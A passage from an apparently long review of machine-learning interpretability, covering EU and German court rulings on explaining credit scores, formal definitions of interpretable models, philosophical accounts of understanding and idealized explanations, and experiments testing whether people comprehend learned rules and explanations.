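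One objection is that networks have all these properties at once. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or more of them, and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. The small network for "if x then y else z" is a possible counterexample, because its textbook says it is difficult to explain why it works. But a patient reader can run all eight cases and see what each of its two hidden neurons does. Whether the network is a counterexample depends on whether this explains why it works. For Søgaard, following the calculation seems to be enough. Facchini and Termine would still call the network semantically opaque if its numbers meant nothing to the reader.

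Even opacity due to size depends partly on the user. Müller reserves "deep opacity" for opacity that experts cannot possibly remove. Humphreys has a similar category, but Zednik points out that what is impossible in Humphreys's sense depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the number of cases that qualify. Size prevents everyone from following the whole calculation, but only some users need to do that. A bank teller can still learn the date format, and a regulator can still test whether a foreign birthplace raises the risk score.

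### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how these causes can occur separately in practice. A mobile operator refused a contract to a customer identified only as CK, who complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind her credit score, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more.

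The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this information didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

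CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company had to hand over. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the information.

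Most of the items on this list would remedy secrecy. The Court of Justice, to which the Viennese court referred the case, instead considered first why CK needed the information. The regulation gives people a right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. It also requires companies to inform them in a concise and intelligible form. The court concluded that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet these requirements.

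CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This had to cover any difference between the actual assessment and the result the company had attributed to equal weighting. The court added that a complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, which answers the applicant's "what" question without requiring her to read mathematics.

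A court with an expert can examine a formula that would be useless to CK. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK still has to rely on the court for any check that requires material she can't see.

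The judgment deals with secrecy and lack of training more fully than with scale. A company can rerun a model of any size with a changed input to see how the output changes. Describing the principles the model actually applied is much harder if the company's own engineers can't follow the model, and the judgment doesn't explain how they should do so.

German courts have since faced the same problem with SCHUFA, a large credit bureau. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) described four pending cases about how much the bureau must reveal about the origin of its scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and sent the four cases back to Dresden. The bureau must explain how it weighs each type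 of data. Weights alone can still mislead applicants, as the weight on savings in the loan model would.

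## What it means to understand the mapping a model has learned

An applicant can read every weight in the loan model correctly and still wrongly believe that savings improve the chances of a loan. Neither secrecy nor a lack of training explains the error, because the applicant has seen the whole model and made no mistake in arithmetic. Computer scientists have tried to define the missing understanding by listing properties of the model or by comparing the reader's predictions with the model's answers. Philosophers mostly ask what the reader can do with the knowledge, and they disagree about whether a simplified, partly false explanation can give real understanding.

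### Lipton's three forms of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent:

- **Simulatability**: a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability**: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
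- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training algorithm. For linear models, they can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

The loan model passes the first two tests easily. Anyone can work out 2j − 3d + s in a few seconds, and each part has a plain meaning. For example, a past default counts heavily against the applicant. But a reader can do the sum and understand each part while still wrongly believing that savings affect the decision. Running the model once gives only one answer, so the reader would have to compare all four pairs of applicants who differ only in savings to discover that savings never matter. Reading the parts can even cause the mistake, because the weight on savings is positive.

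Another reason Lipton gives for not trusting weights is that they depend on which other inputs the model has. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also show who is old, very young or immunodeficient.

| Group | Vaccinated: flu cases | Unvaccinated: flu cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
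| Young | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a positive weight, as though the vaccine caused flu. When age is added as an input, the weight becomes negative, because vaccinated people are less likely to get flu in both age groups. Both weights correctly describe an association in the data, but a reader who knows only one of them may draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

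Like Søgaard, Lipton holds that a model can be too large to understand even when every part is clear. He argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs or a very deep tree. He also notes that simulatability could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. In a full tree with 20 yes/no tests on every branch, a loan application goes through only 20 tests, but the tree has more than a million endpoints. A clerk could process any application by hand without understanding the lending policy as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

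Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later treated the three forms as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. If the lender renames its inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and doesn't reveal what they stand for, outsiders can still calculate 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ but can't explain its parts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open mathematical process from input to output, so the term describes the trained model instead of the training algorithm.

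Knowing the training algorithm would not correct the mistake about savings. The lender might learn from it that retraining on the same data will produce the same weights, but not how those weights affect an applicant.

### When the user and the model agree

A more direct test is to compare what the user expects with what the model does. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a model as interpretable to a user when two routes from an input always lead to the same result. On one route, the model processes the input and someone translates its output into the user's terms. On the other, someone translates the input first and the user predicts the answer. They draw the two routes as a diagram, which amounts to this equation:

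t_Y(f(x)) = f_h(t_X(x)) for every input x

- x is the input in the form the model receives, such as (1, 1, 1).
- f is the learned mapping.
- t_X translates the input into terms the user knows.
- f_h is the user's mental model, which takes a description in those terms and gives the answer the user expects.
- t_Y translates the model's output into the user's terms.

For the applicant with a job, a past default and savings, the model receives (1, 1, 1) and outputs 0, which t_Y translates as "refuse". On the other route, t_X translates (1, 1, 1) as "has a job, has defaulted, has savings", and a user whose mental model is "approve people with a job and no past default" also expects a refusal. This user predicts the other seven outputs correctly too, so the equation holds for every input.

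Suppose another user believes that savings make up for a past default if the applicant has a job. This user wrongly expects an approval for (1, 1, 1) but predicts the other seven answers correctly. Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call the model partially interpretable for this user. The score of seven out of eight measures the fidelity of the user's mental model, just as it would for a written rule. It has the same weakness as other fidelity scores, because the one wrong answer concerns exactly the people who would save money in vain if they held this belief.

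A bad translation can make the equation fail for every possible mental model. Suppose the lender's summary of each application translates both d = 0 and d = 1 as "has a credit record". The model approves (1, 0, 0) and refuses (1, 1, 0), but the user reads that both applicants have a job, a credit record and no savings. Any f_h must give identical descriptions the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of the applicants.

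Other mistranslations are harder to notice. If the summary swaps the labels, so that d = 1 reads "no past default" and d = 0 reads "past default", a user who expects approvals for people with a clean record will at first make wrong predictions. After seeing enough decisions, the user may settle on "approve people with a job and a past default" and predict all eight answers correctly. The equation then holds, even though the user has the lender's policy on defaults backwards. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example in which a model's labels for the digits zero and one are swapped and the two routes still agree. They conclude that agreement alone can't show which translation is right.

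### Why a table of answers is not enough

The equation also allows the user's mental model to be anything, including a printed list of every input and its answer. A user with this list can predict every answer without needing to know the reason for any of them. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because someone only has to find a translation and a mental model that fit.

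For the loan model the list has eight rows, and a patient reader would soon find the pattern. With twenty yes/no inputs, a user could still look up any applicant in a database, but would have to compare 524,288 pairs of rows to find out whether savings ever matter. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so nobody could write the list down. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is usually put at around 10⁸⁰, which an image of 17 by 17 pixels would exceed.) Checking only the training examples takes less work but doesn't guarantee agreement on new examples.

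*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls a user's ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)". Much of the same group then developed a fuller set of conditions in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026). That paper sets out three premises that a model must meet to be interpretable for a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding when each word applies, and limited time and computing power.

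The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. Barbiero and colleagues test this by changing an object. If a change makes an apple look larger to the user, the model's score for "size" must also rise, by any amount. In the loan case, changing a clean record to one with a default must raise the value the summary calls "past default". The swapped labels fail this test, even though they passed the test of agreement.

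The concepts alone must determine the model's output. A lender that secretly also used postcodes would violate this premise, because two applicants with the same job, default status and savings could get different decisions. The premise also limits how many cases a user has to check. If an image model's output depends on only three yes/no concepts, there are eight combinations to check, however many pixels the image has. The user still needs some assurance that the model recognizes the concepts correctly in new images.

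The model must combine the concepts only in ways the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which could have a precise meaning even though no human could use it. This premise rules out the long list of answers, unless somebody can condense it.

To make the third premise testable, they describe a family of functions by a change that leaves its members as they were. For a user who can reason only about straight-line relationships, the change is to replace a function's value at c with the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

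f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

One test of a mapping is whether the average of its outputs at c + δ and c − δ equals its output at c. A straight line passes because the average of c + δ and c − δ is c, but the curve c² fails because the average of (c + δ)² and (c − δ)² is c² + δ². A developer can use such a test to check a model or to restrict its design before training.

A model that one person can understand may be too complex for another. The paper on symmetries illustrates this with a model that leans toward "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce it, but a researcher who can add a term for both inputs being yes can. The example is clear, but it may not describe real students well, since most would understand "exactly one of the two" immediately. The models people can understand need not match a family of mathematical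 functions, and only experiments with people can show where their limits are.

### How real models measure up to the premises

Barbiero and colleagues tested the premises on several existing models. To test for shared concepts, they made copies of an image of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red, then showed them to three models that handle both images and text. The models' answers mostly differed, and they often ranked the images wrongly. Two of the models could give a different answer when the same pair of images appeared in the opposite order. The word "red" in a model's output was therefore weak evidence that the model used the word as people do.

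The model that made the most mistakes contained the information needed to order the images correctly. Barbiero and colleagues compared its internal representation of each test image with those of example images they had already sorted by redness. This put every pair in the right order without any retraining. They suggest that the errors arose when the model turned its internal representation into a verbal comparison.

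To test the second premise, Barbiero and colleagues measured how far small changes in a model's output could be traced to changes in its concepts, where 0 means entirely and 1 means not at all. When they prompted the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with an answer, the scores were above 0.8, so the written reasoning accounted for little of what determined the next word. They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model that its developers built around named concepts. Leaving out the concepts that it had learned without human labels, they found that about 500 of the remaining 33,000 or so brought the score below 0.1.

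Five hundred concepts are still far more than a person can combine mentally, so Steerling-8B fails the third premise, though it comes close to meeting the second. The easy way to meet the third is to keep only the 16 most active concepts, so that the output depends on exactly those 16. When the researchers did this, the model's predictions got worse.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* nevertheless concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Its experiments only partly support this. The researchers trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. A model that could use only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model.

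Adding a second component, which the paper calls a residual, closed most of the gap by using information that the concepts didn't capture. In the researchers' preferred design, a user can switch the residual off to recover the concept-only model, and changing a concept has about the same effect whether the residual is on or off. But the good predictions depend on the residual, and while it is on, the concepts alone don't determine the output, so a user who knows all the concepts may still not know what the model will do.

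The premises also explain why linear models and decision trees are not interpretable when their inputs mean nothing to the user. A linear model that works directly on pixels has a simple formula, but no single pixel corresponds to anything a person would look for in a photograph. Lipton made much the same point when he excluded models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs from decomposability. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their three premises cover everything that interpretability requires.

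### Understanding as a set of abilities

The loan model suggests that something is still missing. Someone who calculates 2j − 3d + s correctly for each applicant gets the same answer as the model in all eight cases. If they also know what the inputs mean and can handle a weighted sum, the three premises hold too. They may still mistakenly tell a refused applicant to save more. Working through the cases would reveal the mistake, but the equation only requires them to get each answer right when asked.

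Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding an AI system as a set of abilities, grouped into six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The equation tests only the ability to predict. The person with the calculator would predict well but intervene badly, if intervening includes advising applicants on what to change, and might also explain badly.

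Speith and colleagues prefer to describe understanding in terms of abilities rather than theories about a person's internal mental states, because researchers can observe abilities. They mention a study in which people had to explain how everyday objects work and systematically overestimated their own understanding. A user who feels well informed about a loan decision may therefore be no better at predicting the next one.

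The abilities that matter depend on the user's purpose, much as the questions in Zednik's scheme depend on the user's role. On this view, asking whether a user understands a model is too vague without specifying which ability the user needs.

Philosophers had already linked understanding to abilities. Speith and colleagues cite Alison Hills, who studies what it takes to understand why something is true. The abilities she lists include following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. An applicant who can recite the lender's rule but can't say what it means for a friend with a clean record lacks the last of these abilities.

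Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) also draws on this work, but defines the field's other terms using the concept of understanding. He calls a model interpretable, or transparent, to a person who can understand it well enough. A model is explainable to a person if it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand why it made a decision. On this account, following a model's mathematics and receiving helpful words, which Doran and colleagues distinguish, are two ways of coming to understand the model.

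According to Fleisher, accepting an explanation and being able to use its information about causal patterns is sufficient for understanding why something happened. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens to one thing when someone changes another and leaves the rest alone. In the loan model, removing a past default turns a refusal into an approval for anyone with a job. Adding savings doesn't change the decision for anyone, so an applicant who believes savings would help has one of the causal patterns wrong. An applicant who accepts the correct patterns and can use them to decide what to do next understands the refusal, even without knowing any of the weights.

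Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What Is Interpretability?*, separate explaining from understanding more sharply. They argue that a neural network's output can have a good explanation that is too complicated for people to follow. In their account, a person interprets an explanation by using it to produce another that is easier to understand. The loan formula already explains a refusal, and replacing it with the rule about jobs and defaults interprets that explanation. The full record of a large network's calculations would also be an explanation, even if it were useless to the customer. More complexity would only make it harder to interpret.

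### Explanations that are partly false

The accounts differ most on explanations that simplify a model at the cost of some errors. Such explanations often come from LIME, a program that approximates an opaque model for cases similar to a given one. As Fleisher describes it, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by changing the salary on a loan application, and runs the original model on each one to get its classification. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original case. The user sees which inputs have the largest weights in that formula.

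Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who object that explanations from programs such as LIME are rationalizations and leave people with only "ersatz understanding". He restates their objection as follows: the explanation calculates something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding, so programs such as LIME don't provide it.

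Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they rule out understanding, since scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up negligible space and never attracted one another. The more complicated van der Waals equation makes more accurate predictions by allowing for the attraction between real molecules. Students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats share food with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.

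A simplification of this kind is called an idealization, and Fleisher uses three signs to distinguish it from a mistake. An idealization makes a model simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no important difference, and directs attention to the pattern the user cares about. He concedes that simplicity alone proves little, because anyone can invent a simple and false model. The explanation must also predict the original model's behavior reasonably well.

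The loan model shows how a false account of a calculation can be more helpful than the true one. A linear formula fitted to all eight answers, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, comes out as

0.25 + 0.5j − 0.5d + 0s

If any output above 0.5 counts as an approval, this formula gives the right decision for every applicant. It gives savings a weight of zero, although the real weight is 1. But the zero correctly shows the applicant that savings don't affect the decision, which is what Fleisher means by marking a factor that makes no difference. A developer who plans to change the weights would still need the real formula.

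In its paper on symmetries, Barbiero's group rejects traditional methods that score the importance of each input, because they don't reduce the inputs to a smaller set containing everything relevant. This leaves a user with too many cases to check. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by the same group, adds that an opaque model could combine its inputs in infinitely many ways and still give almost the same predictions, so a list of important inputs need not reflect how the model works. Fleisher could accept this for a user who only wants to know what would change the decision, but it is a serious problem for anyone who has to repair the model.

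Erasmus and colleagues accommodate both sides by allowing an interpretation to be approximate, as long as nobody confuses it with one that preserves the original explanation exactly. How much error is acceptable then depends on what the user wants to do, as an account based on abilities would also suggest.

Scientists have an advantage over loan applicants, however, because they know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working. The cruder rule "approve people with a job" is exactly right for applicants who have never defaulted, so a lender could give it to them as a harmless simplification. An applicant with a job and a past default would see immediately that something was wrong, because they met the rule and were not approved.

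The applicant most at risk has no job and a past default. The explanation's rule predicts a refusal, which matches the model's decision. The applicant finds a job, applies again and is refused again because of the default. Fleisher requires the reasons a lender gives for a refusal to be true, and lacking a job was one obstacle. But to act on that reason successfully, the applicant also needed to know that the rule covers only people with a clean record.

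## Testing whether people comprehend a learned model

A lender can test whether applicants understand its rule about jobs and defaults by showing them the rule and asking what the model would decide about other people. Researchers have run many such experiments and found that a model's form doesn't reliably predict how well people do. Showing people a model's formula can make them worse at predicting its answers, and giving them an explanation in plain words can make them worse at a task.

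### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs by how well people can understand what they have learned, as well as by accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues summarize his three criteria:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the program also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does the task better than someone who has only studied the training data.

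Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that "weak" means only that the program doesn't have to tell anyone what it has learned, not that it performs badly. They also recall Michie's earlier idea of a "human window", the range of material that a brain with limited memory and computing power can handle. A program may store its knowledge in any form, provided that what it communicates falls within this window.

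The strong criterion is close to Doran and colleagues' definition of a comprehensible system. A developer can check whether a system meets it by looking at the output. The ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people, including a comparison group that sees only examples. According to Muggleton's group, nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the following three decades, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure comprehension.

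### A reading test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues modeled their measure on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. A child reads that people long thought chimpanzees the cleverest animals after humans but that dolphins may be cleverer, and then answers a question about the text. For a program P and a group of people S, the measure is

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again

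Researchers test the ultra-strong criterion by comparing two groups of people. One studies a set of examples E, and the other studies M(E), the program a machine learned from them. The machine meets the criterion if C(S, M(E)) is greater than C(S, E). For example, if people who have read the loan rule classify 95% of new applicants correctly, while people who have seen only a few past decisions classify 70% correctly, the first group has learned something from the rule that the second did not learn from the examples.

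The ban on a second look at the program matters because a reader could otherwise pass by looking up answers in a printed list. Defining interpretability by agreement alone had this weakness. If the list is taken away before the questions begin, the reader needs something short enough to remember.

The result also depends on who takes the test. Readers would score poorly on even a simple program if they didn't know the language it was written in.

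### Naming family relations

The first experiment took place in April 2016 with students of cognitive science at the University of Osnabrück. All of them had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of rules. Muggleton and colleagues gave them a family tree and four programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor" but called each relation only p. In words, one version of the grandparent program was:

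- X is p to Y if X is p1 to some Z, and Z is p1 to Y.
- X is p1 to Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is p1 to Y if X is the mother of Y.

Here p1 is an added intermediate concept, "parent". Each student saw two programs with this concept and two without it. The concept shortens the program for "great-grandparent" the most, from eight rules to three. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes. The students also had to say what p meant, either before or after answering seven questions about each program. In five of the questions they had to say whether p held between two individuals, and in the other two they had to say for whom it held.

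Of 87 students, three didn't finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. The table gives the mean scores of the other 78, out of 7, with the number of students in brackets.

| Relation | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
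| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who could name the relation scored higher on every program. The gap was widest for "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Students who named this relation wrongly did little better than guessing, which would get 2.5 of the five yes/no questions right on average. Their wrong names were typically too general, such as "related". "Ancestor" always came last, so tiredness may have lowered its scores.

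It is less clear whether naming a rule helps people use it. In a small pilot study, some students wrote down names unprompted before answering, which suggested that it does. But in the main experiment, students who had to think of a name first did no better on the questions. Muggleton and colleagues concede that working out the answers well may instead make it easier for students to recognize the relation. On this evidence, a correct name is a good sign that someone has understood a program, but asking people for a name doesn't make them understand it.

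Names that come with the program seem to help people understand it. Muggleton and colleagues report that students understood the programs better with the names "father" and "mother" than with q1 and q2, although the logic was identical. Rules about hidden neurons may therefore be hard to understand, because those neurons don't come with names.

The intermediate concept made much less difference. It raised scores only for "great-grandparent" with the coded names, among students who named the relation after answering the questions. The effect was marginal (p = 0.09), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. One such result is weak evidence when there are so many combinations of program and condition to compare.

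Two details of the experiment make the scores harder to interpret. The program appeared again beside the first question, or beside the request for a name, although the definition of comprehensibility doesn't allow a second look, so part of the score may reflect reading instead of memory. As printed in the paper, the "grandfather" program with the intermediate concept defines a parent of someone's father, which includes paternal grandmothers and excludes maternal grandfathers. If students saw it in that form, some of the 46 names marked wrong for this relation may have been reasonable.

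### Learning a rule in an invented chemistry

In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. They disguised the grandparent problem as an invented branch of chemistry in which some pairs of substances react "exothermically". A learning system called Metagol found the correct rules from a few positive and negative examples. The researchers tested whether 43 students, again with a good background in Prolog and logic, could find them too.

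Of the 22 students who first received only the examples, 13 tried to write down the rule and one succeeded. The researchers excluded this student from the averages. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, the same students averaged 5.24 on a second set of questions. Including the successful student, who got full marks both times, would raise the averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3.

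The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 somewhat overstates the effect of the rules, because by the second test the students had spent longer on the problem and had answered similar questions before. The remaining 21 participants provide a cleaner comparison. They did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules immediately and averaged 4.33, still more than twice the score of the students who had only examples. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

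The score of 1.76 is also lower than guessing on the yes/no questions would give. Many students had probably answered "don't know" or confidently followed a wrong rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from students becoming willing to answer once they had some basis for an answer.

Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It shows that people can use a learned rule that they could hardly have found by themselves, but it covers only one relation and about 20 people in each group, all of whom already knew the language the rules were written in. The researchers note that the criterion can be met only when the machine has learned something correct. If Metagol's rules had been wrong, a student who understood them perfectly would have misjudged new cases.

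### Explanations that made players worse

Much of the same group then looked for cases in which a machine's explanation does harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured what they call the explanatory effect:

explanatory effect = performance after studying the machine's explanation − performance after studying examples alone

An explanation is beneficial if it improves people's comprehension and harmful if it reduces it. The researchers first tried to teach people noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), using text and pictures based on rules that a program had learned. Three trials, with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed.

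The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines on a noughts-and-crosses board, but few people would notice. Everyone practiced on nine positions and learned which moves were right, and one group also received explanations of why. For the main analysis, the researchers chose 58 of the 90 online workers, 29 in each group, whose starting performance was neither very good nor very bad.

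| Position | What the explanation taught | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | None found |
| Win in two moves | Threaten two lines at once, while the opponent threatens none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat that the opponent must block, so that the position is then a win in two | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation can't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem without it. This is why nobody gained from being told how to complete a line. And it does harm if it is too complex for people to learn fully. They estimate the number of programs that a learner must choose among as

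mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for building rules, p the number of basic relations, and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each further rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. The researchers put the limit at two rules for the online workers (1,024 possibilities) and at four for a group of students (about a million). The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, or about 34 billion possibilities.

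The formula makes the limit look more exact than it is. The researchers set the limits based on how much of the strategy people could describe in the same experiments, so they didn't predict the harm in advance. They could compare the scores of only nine students, two without explanations and seven with them.

Online workers who had read the explanations got better at winning in two moves, but only 2 of their 37 written answers described that strategy well. Using a rule and stating it are different abilities, as Speith and colleagues' account of understanding would suggest, so a researcher who tested only one could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

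Teaching material in steps may keep it within people's limits. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. The method was merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted rows into longer ones. People learned better when they practiced merging before sorting rather than after, and some rediscovered efficient strategies like merge sort on their own. Participants who also received machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies with better results. In the family experiment, students were introduced to the concept of a parent and the relation built on it at the same time, which may be one reason the concept helped so little.

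### Explanations written by language models

In all these experiments, people had to turn the learned rules into readable text, or the readers had to know Prolog. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write this text instead. The task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the components that might be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such components, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits.

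A learning program first found this strategy and expressed it as logical rules. Two language models trained on computer code described what the rules did, and a larger model turned the descriptions into an explanation for people without technical training. Three models then graded these explanations and preferred them to the handwritten texts from the group's earlier experiments, including the one on the Island Game. The researchers read the top quarter themselves before choosing, and found that some highly rated explanations made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected.

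The trial compared 40 people who learned from practice alone, 62 who also read the language models' explanations, and 42 who instead read a short text by an expert. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task, so the language models' explanations failed the ultra-strong criterion.

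The researchers then divided the participants by their performance on the first problem. Among the 56 who had started well, those given the expert's text did clearly better on circuits than either of the other groups, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage over practice alone. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it leaves fewer than 20 people per group on average, so the result is only a starting point for further work. They suspect that the models' explanations were too long. The expert's text was brief and concentrated on the decision rule, while the models' explanations were well organized but wordy, and the grading did not penalize wordiness.

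The trial used models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since released far stronger models, which might well write better explanations. The grading problem is harder to dismiss, because the models gave high marks to texts that taught people nothing measurable. Developers still have to test an explanation on readers to find out whether it works.

### Tables, trees and rules

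In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues had people solve problems using models with the same content in several formats. According to Muggleton and colleagues' summary, people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and also preferred them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each, like the table of eight loan applicants. This result counts against Molnar's view that rules are probably the most interpretable kind of model, at least for people who need to look up an answer. However, the participants could consult the models while they worked, and a table may be harder to remember than a rule.

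How rules are combined also affects how well people understand them. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does, so a reader of the fifth rule has to keep the first four in mind. In a decision set, each rule can be read separately. Muggleton and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people with a decision set answered questions faster and more accurately than people with a decision list. They were also three times as accurate when describing a whole class of cases in words.

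Smaller models are usually easier to use, but size is only a rough guide. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reviews the evidence. Huysmans's group found that people using larger models were slower, less accurate and less confident, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people coped with them. But in a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students judged larger models to be more understandable when the subject was employment contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about. The students preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses, which they probably knew less about.

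Huysmans's group recorded what people could do with a model, while Allahyari and Lavesson asked people for their opinions. People may feel that they understand a detailed model and still make more mistakes with it than with a simpler one.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Some tests, such as the family experiment, count an answer as correct if it matches the model's, so someone who reproduces the model's errors gets full marks. Deciding when to overrule a model, as a bank employee may have to, is a different skill. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both skills in four online experiments with 3,800 people.

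The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model changed. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. They guessed each prediction before it appeared.

None of the participants had special training. As the researchers had expected, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing the model's output. But those who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model guessed worse than any other group, including those who saw no weights. Yet the eight-input model with visible weights is a standard example of an interpretable system in Doran and colleagues' sense.

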